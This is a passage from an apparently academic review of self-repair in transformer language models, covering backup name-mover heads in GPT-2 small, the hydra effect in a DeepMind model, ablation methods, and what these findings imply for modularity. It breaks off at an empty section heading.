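# Self-repair, backup heads and the hydra effect as evidence against clean modularity in transformers

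## Transformer components, ablation and three meanings of modularity

Self-repair occurs when researchers disable one part of a neural network and later parts change their output in ways that make up for some of the loss. It often happens in transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across an early case in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind and named it after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

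Self-repair complicates mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into parts that a person can understand. Researchers in that field usually divide a network into components and often disable a component to find out what it does. If other components change in response, researchers may misjudge what the disabled one normally does. The division into components may also be a mistake. Self-repair could mean that transformers have no separable modules and work through many interdependent parts. A more modest interpretation is that the modules exist but overlap in what they do. Telling these apart requires some detail about how a transformer produces its output.

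### How a transformer scores the next token

A language model takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score as a candidate to come next. The later studies of self-repair adopted a description of this process from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector starts the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. If $z^{l}$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, and $a^{l}$ and $m^{l}$ are the outputs of that layer's two halves, then

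$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}.$$

The term $a^{l}$ comes from an attention layer, which consists of several heads running in parallel. Heads are the only components that move information between token positions. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of vectors extracted from their residual streams, and adds a linear transformation of that average to the stream at its own position. The term $m^{l}$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which passes the vector at each position separately through a large set of neurons. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

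Elhage and colleagues showed that the output of an attention layer is exactly a sum with one term per head. Standard presentations instead stack the heads' outputs and multiply the stack by one large matrix, which is the same calculation but makes the heads look entangled. Each head also works in a small subspace of the residual stream, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact. The architecture therefore readily allows modules, but finding out whether training produces them requires studying the trained model.

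After the last layer, the residual stream at the final position is the original token vector plus everything that the layers have added. The model rescales this total (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores are the logits. For a candidate token $y$,

$$\text{logit}(y) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i c_i \cdot w_y ,$$

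where $c_i$ is the output of component $i$, with the original token vector counted as a component, $w_y$ is the unembedding vector for $y$, and $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the numbers in the whole residual stream. This is the form for RMSNorm, the normalisation in the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, with its learned scaling folded into $w_y$. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average and adds a learned constant. In both cases the size of the divisor depends on all the components together, and that makes it the one place in this last step where the components are not simply summed.

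The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only differences between logits affect them. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a specific wrong answer. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Other studies track only the logit of the correct token, after shifting all the logits so that their average is zero.

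### Ablation, direct effect and total effect

Ablating a component means overwriting its output while the model runs. Researchers use three main conventions for choosing the replacement.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one, and zeroing removes that average along with the information specific to the input. They also found the results noisy, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Their reference sentences had the same grammar as the test sentences but three unrelated names, so that no name was the natural answer. The average keeps what is constant across the set, such as the fact that a head is outputting a name, and loses what varies, such as which name it is.

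Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on a different input. The replacement is therefore a value the model actually produces, though any single replacement also reflects incidental features of the input it came from. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts and found that individual ones varied a good deal, but on average they brought the ablated layer's contribution to roughly zero.

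These conventions can give different results, so the size of an effect means little unless we know which ablation produced it. For this reason, *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) repeats its experiments on GPT-2 small under both mean and zero ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats all three conventions as different doses on a single scale, which experimenters apply without having chosen the dose. Its evidence comes from one task, a True/False verdict read at a single token.

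The total effect of ablating a component is the change in the answer's score when everything after the component is free to respond. The direct effect is what the component adds to the score by itself, with every other component held as it was. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines the direct effect as the component's own term in the sum, $c_i \cdot w_y / \sigma$. Zeroing the component while freezing everything else, including $\sigma$, at its value from the undisturbed run lowers the score by exactly this amount. Only components at the final token position have a direct effect, because a head's output at an earlier position can reach the answer only through a later head that moves the information to the final position.

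McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, removing a useful component had a smaller total effect than its direct effect. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because the component's own contribution disappears and later components that relied on it may also go wrong. A replication in *MURANO* (2026), a software package for interpretability experiments, found a wide gap between the two effects. It tested the three heads that contributed most to the right name when all other heads were frozen. Mean-ablating them together barely changed the logit difference, which went from 3.484 to 3.520. Backup heads, which contribute much more once the main heads are gone, are one reason for such gaps.

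### Calculating self-repair

Rushing and Nanda define the amount of self-repair after the ablation of a head as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} ,$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. Take a head with a direct effect of 0.5. Resample ablation brings its direct effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. If nothing else responded, the logit would also fall by 0.5. Suppose it falls by only 0.2. Then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the rest of the model has made good three fifths of the loss.

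If the logit in this example fell by 0.7, the formula would give −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call that downstream breakage, because later components are doing worse without the head. For a head that pushes against the correct answer, the signs reverse. Removing it should raise the logit, so a response that holds the logit down counts as repair even though the number is negative. Self-repair can also exceed the loss, and on some tokens Rushing and Nanda saw the correct answer's logit rise after they ablated a head that had been supporting it.

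The formula also shows where the 0.3 must come from. The logit is a sum of direct effects, so with $\sigma$ held fixed, the change in the logit equals the change in the head's direct effect plus the changes in all the others. Self-repair is therefore the total change in the other components' direct effects, together with any change in the normalisation. McGrath and colleagues calculate their "compensatory effect" by adding up the changes in direct effect across the later layers. This total doesn't show how the changes are distributed. One later head may supply all of it, a hundred neurons may supply a little each, or large increases and decreases may nearly cancel.

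### Three meanings of modularity

"Modular" has at least three meanings that bear on these measurements, and a transformer could be modular in one of them and fail another.

The plainest is that effects add up. A transformer may seem to have this property by construction, since the residual stream is a sum. But the sum concerns outputs, and it holds in a damaged model as well as in an intact one. The effects of ablations add up only if removing component A costs the same whether or not component B is present. If $\Delta(A)$ is the effect of ablating A, the interaction effect is

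$$I_{AB} = \Delta(A \text{ and } B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B),$$

and it is zero when the two effects are independent. For the main heads and backup heads in GPT-2 small, *Mechanistic Tomography* finds that it is not.

Causal modularity comes from the theory of causation and concerns the rules that relate variables. A causal model assigns each variable an equation that determines its value from its causes. *Causal Models* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a gas grill, in which the gas level and the igniter set the flame and the flame cooks the meat. Pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match overrides the rule for the flame. This changes how the meat turns out, but not the rule connecting flame to meat. Another entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, explains that the computer scientist Judea Pearl makes this a general feature of causal models,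 in which each equation stands for a mechanism that one can disrupt without disrupting the others. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, denies that all causal systems allow one to change each effect separately. In her example of a toaster, bolts fix the bread rack to the lever, so nothing can move the rack alone while the toaster stays intact. McGrath and colleagues model a transformer in Pearl's way, with an ablation replacing one component's function with a constant.

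Near-decomposability, as the economist Herbert Simon described it in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), is a matter of degree. He imagined a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, after several hours the cubicles within a room are at nearly the same temperature while the rooms still differ, and after several days the whole building is at almost one temperature. Interactions are strong inside a room and "weak, but not negligible" between rooms. A transformer passes through its layers once for each prediction, so the contrast between hours and days does not carry over easily, but the pattern of strong and weak interactions does. In a nearly decomposable transformer, specialised components would form groups, with strong effects within each group and only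 slight effects between groups. McGrath and colleagues offer some support for this by describing layers as "relatively loosely coupled", since ablating one layer affected only a small number of later ones.

### The argument from self-repair and its rival

The argument against modularity applies to a stricter idea, clean modularity, under which each component makes its own contribution and an experimenter can remove any one component without changing what the others contribute.

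1. If the components of a transformer were clean modules, ablating one would leave the contributions of the others unchanged.
2. When researchers ablate a component of a transformer, the contributions of later components often change.
3. Therefore the components of a transformer are not clean modules.

The logic is valid, and the first premise is true by definition. The second is empirical, and self-repair is direct evidence for it, except for any part that is due to the normalisation. But the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because any model in which later layers use the results of earlier ones violates clean modularity. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced through GPT-2 small, certain heads steer the name-copying heads away from the repeated name. Ablating the steering heads changes what the copying heads contribute. A car's wheels also stop turning without the engine, but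 few people would conclude that engines and wheels are not separate parts. Self-repair differs from this ordinary dependence in that the later components change in ways that preserve the answer.

The larger claim, that transformers work by distributed and interdependent function, depends on the further premise that components which are not clean modules cannot be separable modules in some looser sense. The rival reading rejects this premise. A cellar might have two pumps, the second with its float switch set higher so that it stays idle while the first works. If the first is unplugged, the water rises until the second starts. The second pump's contribution has changed, so the pumps are not clean modules, but they are still two machines that a plumber could remove, test and describe one at a time. On this reading, the residual stream corresponds to the water level, and self-repair shows that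 separable modules overlap in function. Wang and colleagues similarly described the heads they found as instances of "redundant behavior", whereas McGrath and colleagues held that their model showed something more active than redundancy.

If self-repair comes from separable modules that overlap, researchers should be able to find the component that takes over, show that it can do the job without the ablated one, and make the function fail by removing both. If the function is distributed, the recovery should come from many components that normally do different things, none of which could supply the answer alone.

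## Backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues wanted to trace, from input to output, how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. They were looking for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that produces most of the model's behavior on that task, and they found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any part of the circuit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, describe these heads as the first known example of self-repair.

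### The indirect-object task

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something. Wang and colleagues generated thousands of such sentences from 15 templates, with the two names in either order and drawn from a list of 100. A simple algorithm solves all of them:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
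2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of 49%. The logit difference compares only the two names, so a head that raises both their logits equally can make "Mary" more likely without changing the difference.

### The 26-head circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on a test sentence but replaced one head's output, only along the direct path to the logits, with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. A large drop in the logit difference meant that the head contributed to the choice of name. They then used the same method to find which earlier heads influenced these heads. They froze the other attention heads but let the MLP outputs change, so path patching measures slightly more than the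 strict direct effect.

The search produced seven classes of heads. A label such as 9.6 stands for head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | the word after the first "John" | the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | the word after the first "John" |
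| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the last word | the second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the last word | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | the last word | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11, named below | the last word | varies |

That makes 26 heads. The abstract in the conference record for Wang and colleagues' paper gives 28, but the paper itself lists 26.

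The model detects that "John" has occurred before by two routes. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads depend on the previous-token heads, which copy information about "John" onto the next word, "went". When "John" comes up again, the induction heads match it to that information and attend to "went". In other text, an induction head would use this match to predict that "went" will follow again, but here its output indicates the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues also tested these heads on random tokens repeated in the same order. Six of the nine showed the expected behaviour strongly. The other three (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9), which they call "fuzzy", have less clear attention patterns.

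S-inhibition heads carry out the second step of the algorithm (the S stands for subject). They collect the information about the repetition and pass it to the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. This steers the name movers away from "John". The information includes both the identity of the repeated name and its position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with their outputs on altered sentences, in which one signal or both pointed the wrong way. The results roughly followed

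$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t ,$$

where $p$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for a correct, unrelated or reversed name signal. With both reversed, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The formula's average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. Effects nearly add up here, as they should in the plainest sense of modularity, although the things being added are two signals carried by the same four heads and not the contributions of separate components.

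Name movers supply the answer. On average, they placed 59% of their attention on the right name. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) also classified all three name movers as name-copying heads, using only their weights. These results support describing the name movers as separate parts with a definite job.

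The two negative name movers attend to the same name but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that this makes the model's predictions less confident and so reduces the loss when they are wrong.

All the tests of this circuit left the MLP layers in place. Ablating any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all eleven together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The MLP layers may compensate for one another, or a model without eleven of its twelve MLP layers may be too damaged to do the task.

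### Ablating the name movers

Most classes contained several similar heads, so Wang and colleagues suspected that they had overlooked some. To check, they mean-ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18. When they repeated the path patching in the ablated model, several heads that had previously raised the logit difference only slightly now raised it the most. The negative name movers also lowered it less, and head 10.7 now raised it. McDougall and colleagues later attributed 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads, so weaker suppression of the correct name accounted for a good part of the recovery.

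Wang and colleagues classed heads as backup name movers if they gave new support to the right name after the ablation, had an effect above 2%, and belonged to no other class. They call this choice arbitrary. Some S-inhibition heads also supported the right name in the damaged model, but were left out because they already had a class. The count of eight therefore depends on a cut-off, and the model may have no sharp boundary between backup heads and the rest.

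The eight heads also behaved quite differently from one another before the ablation:

- Four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resembled name movers, both in where they attended and in what they wrote.
- Two (10.2 and 11.9) attended equally to both names and copied both. Such a head can be busy in the intact model and still add almost nothing to the logit difference.
- 11.2 attended more to the first "John" and wrote mainly towards "John", which is the wrong answer.
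- 9.7 attended to the second "John" and seemed to track the subjects of clauses. The main text of the paper has it copying that name, but the appendix has it writing negatively.

Only the first four of the eight backup heads resemble name movers. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) re-examined all eight and found the statistical pattern expected of a compensating head only in those four and head 10.2.

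Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, could not have responded to the ablation. They run in parallel with 9.6 and 9.9, which are in the same layer, and before 10.0, so they receive nothing from any of the ablated name movers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* leaves both out of its tests for this reason. They may have qualified as backup heads because the final normalisation or the later MLP layers gave their unchanged output more effect, or because their effect was already close to the cut-off. At most six of the eight heads, then, changed their output because the name movers were ablated.

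### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The usual test of a circuit, which Wang and colleagues call faithfulness, was to ablate everything outside it and see whether it could still do the task. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference, with $|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$.

The backup heads show why faithfulness isn't enough. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and combines their results with an OR, so that either is sufficient. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ can ablate everything else and still get full performance. The explanation is perfectly faithful, but it omits half of what the model uses. Ablating $C_1$ as well exposes the omission, because the full model can still do the task through $C_2$, while nothing remains of the proposed circuit.

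They turned this into a second test, completeness. For every set $K$ of parts of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means that the researcher has ablated the parts in $K$. The circuit has to match the model when both are damaged in the same way, as well as when both are intact.

The OR example justifies the test, but it doesn't describe GPT-2 small well. In the example, the surviving circuit does exactly what it did before the damage, and the output is unchanged because the OR needs only one circuit. Attention heads, however, add their outputs together. If a second set of heads had already been writing "Mary" as strongly as the name movers, path patching would have found it in the intact model, and removing the name movers would still have removed their share of the sum. A recovery to within 5% requires other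 parts of the model to change what they contribute.

A third test, minimality, checks for unnecessary heads in the circuit. A head $v$ passes if there is some set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ after removing $K$ clearly changes the logit difference. Every head passed, though for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Completeness was much harder to satisfy. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets $K$, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They tried ten random sets, then whole classes such as all the name movers, and finally sets built up greedily. For a greedy set they repeatedly drew a few heads at random from what was left of the circuit and added the one that made the most difference. Random sets and whole classes gave small scores. Greedy sets gave scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. (That the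 circuit also kept 87% of the logit difference is a coincidence.)

The researchers ran the same tests on a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which included the three name movers but none of the backup or negative heads. Its logit difference was only about 0.1 away from the model's, so it was more faithful than the larger circuit. But it did far worse than the full model when they ablated random sets of heads or whole classes, because it had no backup heads. Under the greedy search, both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores. Adding the missing heads had made the circuit accurate under the kind of ablation that led to their discovery, but it still differed greatly from the model under the ablations that the greedy search found.

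The greedy sets are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues list four, and each combines heads from at least three classes. One consists of 10.7, 5.5, 2.2 and 4.11, none of which is a name mover. All four sets include an induction head and a previous-token head, which suggests that some of the missing machinery helps detect the repeated name, though four sets from a partly random search are weak evidence for this. The sets do show that the model's tolerance for damage doesn't follow the boundaries between the classes. This would be surprising if each class were a module with its own backup, but it could also mean that the researchers had not yet found all the modules.

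Two other results suggest that the circuit is incomplete. Variengien later tested it by causal scrubbing, which replaces whatever travels along paths outside the circuit with values from another input. He limited the attention heads to the connections in the circuit diagram but left all the MLP layers unrestricted, and the circuit kept about 50% of the logit difference. Wang and colleagues also tried passages that repeat both names, by inserting a remark such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands anything over. The three-step algorithm would discard both names, leaving nothing to output. GPT-2 small still gave the right name the higher logit about 77% of the time, although the average logit difference dropped to 1.23, so it must be using some information that the algorithm leaves out.

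### Ablating the backup heads as well

If the backup heads are separable modules that overlap with the name movers, removing both groups should make the task fail. Wang and colleagues came close to this experiment in their minimality tests, where they removed the heads one after another from the isolated circuit. These tests start from a logit difference of 2.62, lower than the 3.10 implied by the faithfulness score, so the figures are best compared only with one another. Ablating head 9.9 lowered the logit difference to 2.26, and ablating 10.0 as well lowered it to 1.91. Ablating 9.6, the last remaining name mover, then raised it to 2.11.

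With the name movers gone, they removed six of the backup heads in turn:

| Head removed | Logit difference afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10.10 | 1.88 |
| 10.6 | 1.65 |
| 10.2 | 1.49 |
| 10.1 | 1.37 |
| 11.2 | 0.95 |
| 9.7 | 0.81 |

The decline is gradual, and no single head acts as the replacement. The largest drop comes from removing 11.2, the head that mainly wrote towards the wrong name in the intact model, though the order of removal may affect the size of each drop. 11.2 must have changed its behaviour considerably to support the right name, so "an idle copy of a name mover" describes it poorly. The last row shows that removing 9.7 also hurt, so that head had been helping, which supports the appendix's account that it writes against "John".

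With nine heads removed, the circuit still favoured the right name. *Mechanistic Tomography* later found that ablating the three name movers and all eight backup heads in the full model puts the wrong name ahead, as the overlapping-modules reading predicts. But the backup heads are a mixed group, and replacing name movers is unlikely to be the main function of at least some of them. Wang and colleagues found that most of the name movers and backup heads also help to predict the next token in repeated random sequences, where there is no indirect object to find.

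*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and argued that part of it is a general procedure for copying one item from a list of options. Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but they didn't know whether anything similar happened outside this task.

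## The hydra effect and how widely compensation occurs

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in one small model completing one kind of sentence. McGrath and colleagues came across similar behaviour in a much larger model, on a different task, while trying to automate ablation studies. Automating them requires a way to rank components by importance, so that the most important can be examined first, and direct effect and total effect both seem like sensible measures. The two were poorly correlated in most layers of their model, so they investigated why.

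### Ablating one layer at a time

The model belonged to DeepMind's Chinchilla family and had 32 layers. It completed 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. One prompt names the baseball player Honus Wagner and continues "professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, McGrath and colleagues measured the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token relative to the average logit.

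For each prompt, they recorded the direct effect of every attention layer and every MLP layer in the intact model. They then resample-ablated each layer in turn, let the change propagate through the rest of the model, and recorded the direct effects again. Information only flows forward through the layers, so ablating one could affect only later layers. These measurements can't show whether one head in a layer or several produced a change.

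In the illustrated examples, ablating an influential attention layer (layer 18 in one case) made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more to the top token. This is the hydra effect. Many MLP layers had also been lowering the top token's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. Both changes limit the damage, but only the later attention layer adds support that it had not been giving before.

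### Two toy circuits

McGrath and colleagues used a pair of very small circuits to separate these responses. In both, an input $u$ sets the value of a component $x$, so that normally $x = u$. A later component $f$ can read both $x$ and $u$, and the output is

$$y = x + f(x,u).$$

Ablating $x$ means setting it to zero. Two simple choices of $f$ make the total effect of this ablation zero:

$$f(x,u) = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}$$

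$$f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}$$

| Circuit | $f$ when intact | $y$ when intact | $f$ after ablation | $y$ after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | $-u$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Self-repair | $0$ | $u$ | $u$ | $u$ |

In both circuits, the direct effect of $x$ is $u$ and ablating $x$ raises $f$ by $u$, so an experimenter who recorded only the rise couldn't tell the circuits apart. They differ in the value of $f$ before the ablation. In the erasure circuit, $f$ was already cancelling $x$, so the ablation removes a signal that never reached the output. In the self-repair circuit, $f$ was inactive, and its rise preserves an output that $x$ had been producing. This requires $f$ to have its own access to $u$, because $x$ no longer carries it. Some backup heads in GPT-2 small have such access, since they can attend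 to "Mary" themselves.

"Self-repair" has a narrower meaning here than usual. The usual meaning includes weakened erasure, because that also makes the total effect smaller than the direct effect that was lost. The rival reading of the argument against modularity, in which separable modules overlap, fits the second circuit well but fits the first badly, because there one component cancels another instead of serving as its backup.

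### How much the later layers restored

When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer $k$ of a model with $L$ layers, the compensatory effect of the later layers was

$$\text{CE}_k = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(a^l) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(m^l),$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is a layer's direct effect in the ablated model minus its direct effect in the intact one. The second sum starts at $k$ because each layer's MLP comes after its attention. For an ablated MLP layer, both sums start at $k+1$.

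They then fitted a separate straight line for each attention layer, relating the compensatory effect to the direct effect across prompts. The variance explained measures how closely the compensation follows the size of the loss, while the slope measures how much of the loss it restores. If later layers restored exactly a tenth of the loss on every prompt, the variance explained would be 100% but the slope would be only 0.1.

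The fit was poor at both ends of the network. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so there was little direct effect to compensate for. The last layers had few layers after them that could compensate. In between, the relationship was very regular, explaining 92% of the variance at layer 23. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so the repair was incomplete. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

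Neither the 92% nor the 70% measures the hydra effect alone. When the ablated layer was fairly early, the attention layers supplied much of the response. By layer 22 the MLP layers' response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all the compensation came from MLP layers that were erasing less. The most regular compensation in the experiment therefore resembles the erasure circuit, in which no component takes over for the ablated one. The 70% combines the attention and MLP responses, so it overstates how much one attention layer replaces another.

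### Why the layers look loosely coupled

McGrath and colleagues drew their evidence for loosely coupled layers, and so for modularity, from the same experiment. After the ablation, one later attention layer increased its contribution, but the direct effects of the other later attention layers barely changed. If every layer depended closely on every other, ablating one should have disturbed many of them.

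This evidence is limited to a handful of example plots, which the paper describes as largely anecdotal. The plots show only each layer's effect on a single token, so they could miss large changes in what a layer does otherwise. Many MLP layers responded, so they were less isolated than the attention layers.

McGrath and colleagues also raise the possibility that the compensating layer replaces both the lost logit and information that the ablated layer normally provides to later layers. Those later layers would then look undisturbed even if they normally depended on the ablated layer. Ablating both layers together could help test for this dependence, but the researchers ablated only one layer at a time in the 2023 experiment.

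### Dropout and "natural dropout"

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the compensation in GPT-2 small. This is plausible because a network that relies on a single part for a task will fail at it whenever dropout switches that part off, so training should favour networks in which other parts can compensate.

DeepMind trained its 7-billion-parameter model without dropout or the related methods that skip whole layers at random. Since this model compensates anyway, dropout can't be the general explanation. It could still strengthen compensation in models trained with it. Testing that would require models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

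Dropout can't explain much of the compensation in recent models. According to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025), developers do not use it for large language models, because a model that sees its training data only once overfits very little. In the paper's experiments, which included versions of Pythia with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, models performed better without dropout.

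Dropout may even suppress one form of compensation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream when nothing is ablated. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The cosine similarity between the two additions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. If an experimenter weakens a layer in such a model, the next layer has less to reverse, which can look like repair. The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout in these models may be the reason, though two families are limited evidence. GPT-2 compensates without this pattern, so opposition between adjacent layers can't be the only source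 of compensation.

If dropout isn't responsible, it is puzzling that models compensate at all. Nobody removes layers from a model in normal use, so the ability to survive such a loss seems to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that the cause is what they call "natural dropout". Training adjusts all the parameters in small steps, and some steps may break a component by accident. A network with backup components would be harmed less when this happened, so training could favour backups even though the finished model never needs them. McGrath and colleagues present no evidence for this conjecture and mention superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, as another suggested cause.

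Natural dropout would at best explain backup components. It gives no obvious reason for a layer to erase part of an intact layer's output, and erasure caused much of the compensation in their own model. In OLMo 7B, which has published training checkpoints, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent opposition between adjacent layers 5% of the way through training. The opposition had appeared by 21% and then grew stronger, so the model learns it and does not get it from the architecture alone.

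Further training can also change which heads are backups. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small for three more passes on the indirect-object task. Head 10.10, one of the original backup heads, began to act like a name mover, and its contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative name movers also became stronger, although they work against the right answer. Since a backup head can become a main head, "backup" is a poor name for a fixed type of component.

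### Single heads on ordinary text

Both early discoveries came from narrow sets of prompts, and the 2023 experiment removed entire layers, which is severe damage. Rushing and Nanda tested whether compensation also follows milder damage on ordinary text. They resample-ablated one attention head at a time in Pythia-1B and measured the effect on the correct next token across a million tokens of the model's training data. They repeated the experiment on other Pythia models and two sizes of GPT-2, and on Llama-7B with less text.

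Most heads do very little on average, because each is useful on only a small fraction of tokens. Rushing and Nanda therefore also looked at the 2% of tokens on which a given head had its largest direct effect. On these tokens, many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair, as did some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. No attention or MLP layer follows that last layer, so only the final normalisation can account for the repair there.

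The repair was usually partial, leaving a small but noticeable loss, and it varied greatly between heads and tokens. For head 11 in layer 22 of Pythia-410M, the average over 5,000 tokens indicates repair, but on individual tokens the repair ranged from almost none to more than the head had contributed. Head 14 in layer 20 of the same model had sizeable direct effects that were not clearly related to how much ablating it harmed the model's output, which suggests that later components may have compensated for its removal almost completely.

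No simple rule, such as "later layers restore 70% of what a head contributed", fits these results. Rushing and Nanda had thought that ablating something smaller than a layer might give cleaner results, but it didn't. They also avoid summarising repair as one percentage, because many tokens have a direct effect close to zero for a given head, and dividing by it produces absurdly large values. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. Some of it may be a side effect of ablation, which can put a model into internal states that no real input would produce.

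### Heads that seem to have no backup

Compensation is not universal. Rushing and Nanda remark that previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to benefit from self-repair, and they mention the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small as part of a circuit that would be hard to repeat across layers. In their view, some jobs are so basic that the model always leaves them to dedicated heads, while others are too complex to repeat. Their remark about previous-token and induction heads rests on informal observation, and their method is poorly suited to such heads. It measures the recovery of direct effects, whereas a previous-token head mostly works by supplying information to later heads.

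*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) supports this contrast with figures for GPT-2 small. On its prompts, the intact model favored the right name by a logit difference of 2.57. Ablating the three name movers lowered that difference by 0.28, or about 11%. Ablating the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 1.31 and ablating the induction heads by 1.34, about half in each case.

There may still be some repair in those cases. Gong and colleagues ablated a group of heads, then held each remaining head at its intact output so it could not respond. They counted any further loss as repair by that head. They then tested whether this repair could be predicted from how much more each head mattered after the group was ablated. Across tests on name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads, the prediction and the measured repair agreed in direction in 11 of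 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. This suggests that the supposed exceptions have some backup, but not that the backup is large.

Gong and colleagues used the same prediction to choose extra heads for an incomplete induction circuit in eight models outside the GPT-2 family. The chosen heads worked better than randomly selected heads in all eight models, and better than the model's next induction heads in five. In the other three, the next induction heads, which already do the same kind of work, completed the circuit at least as well, as one would expect if modules of one type overlap.

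### Newer and larger models

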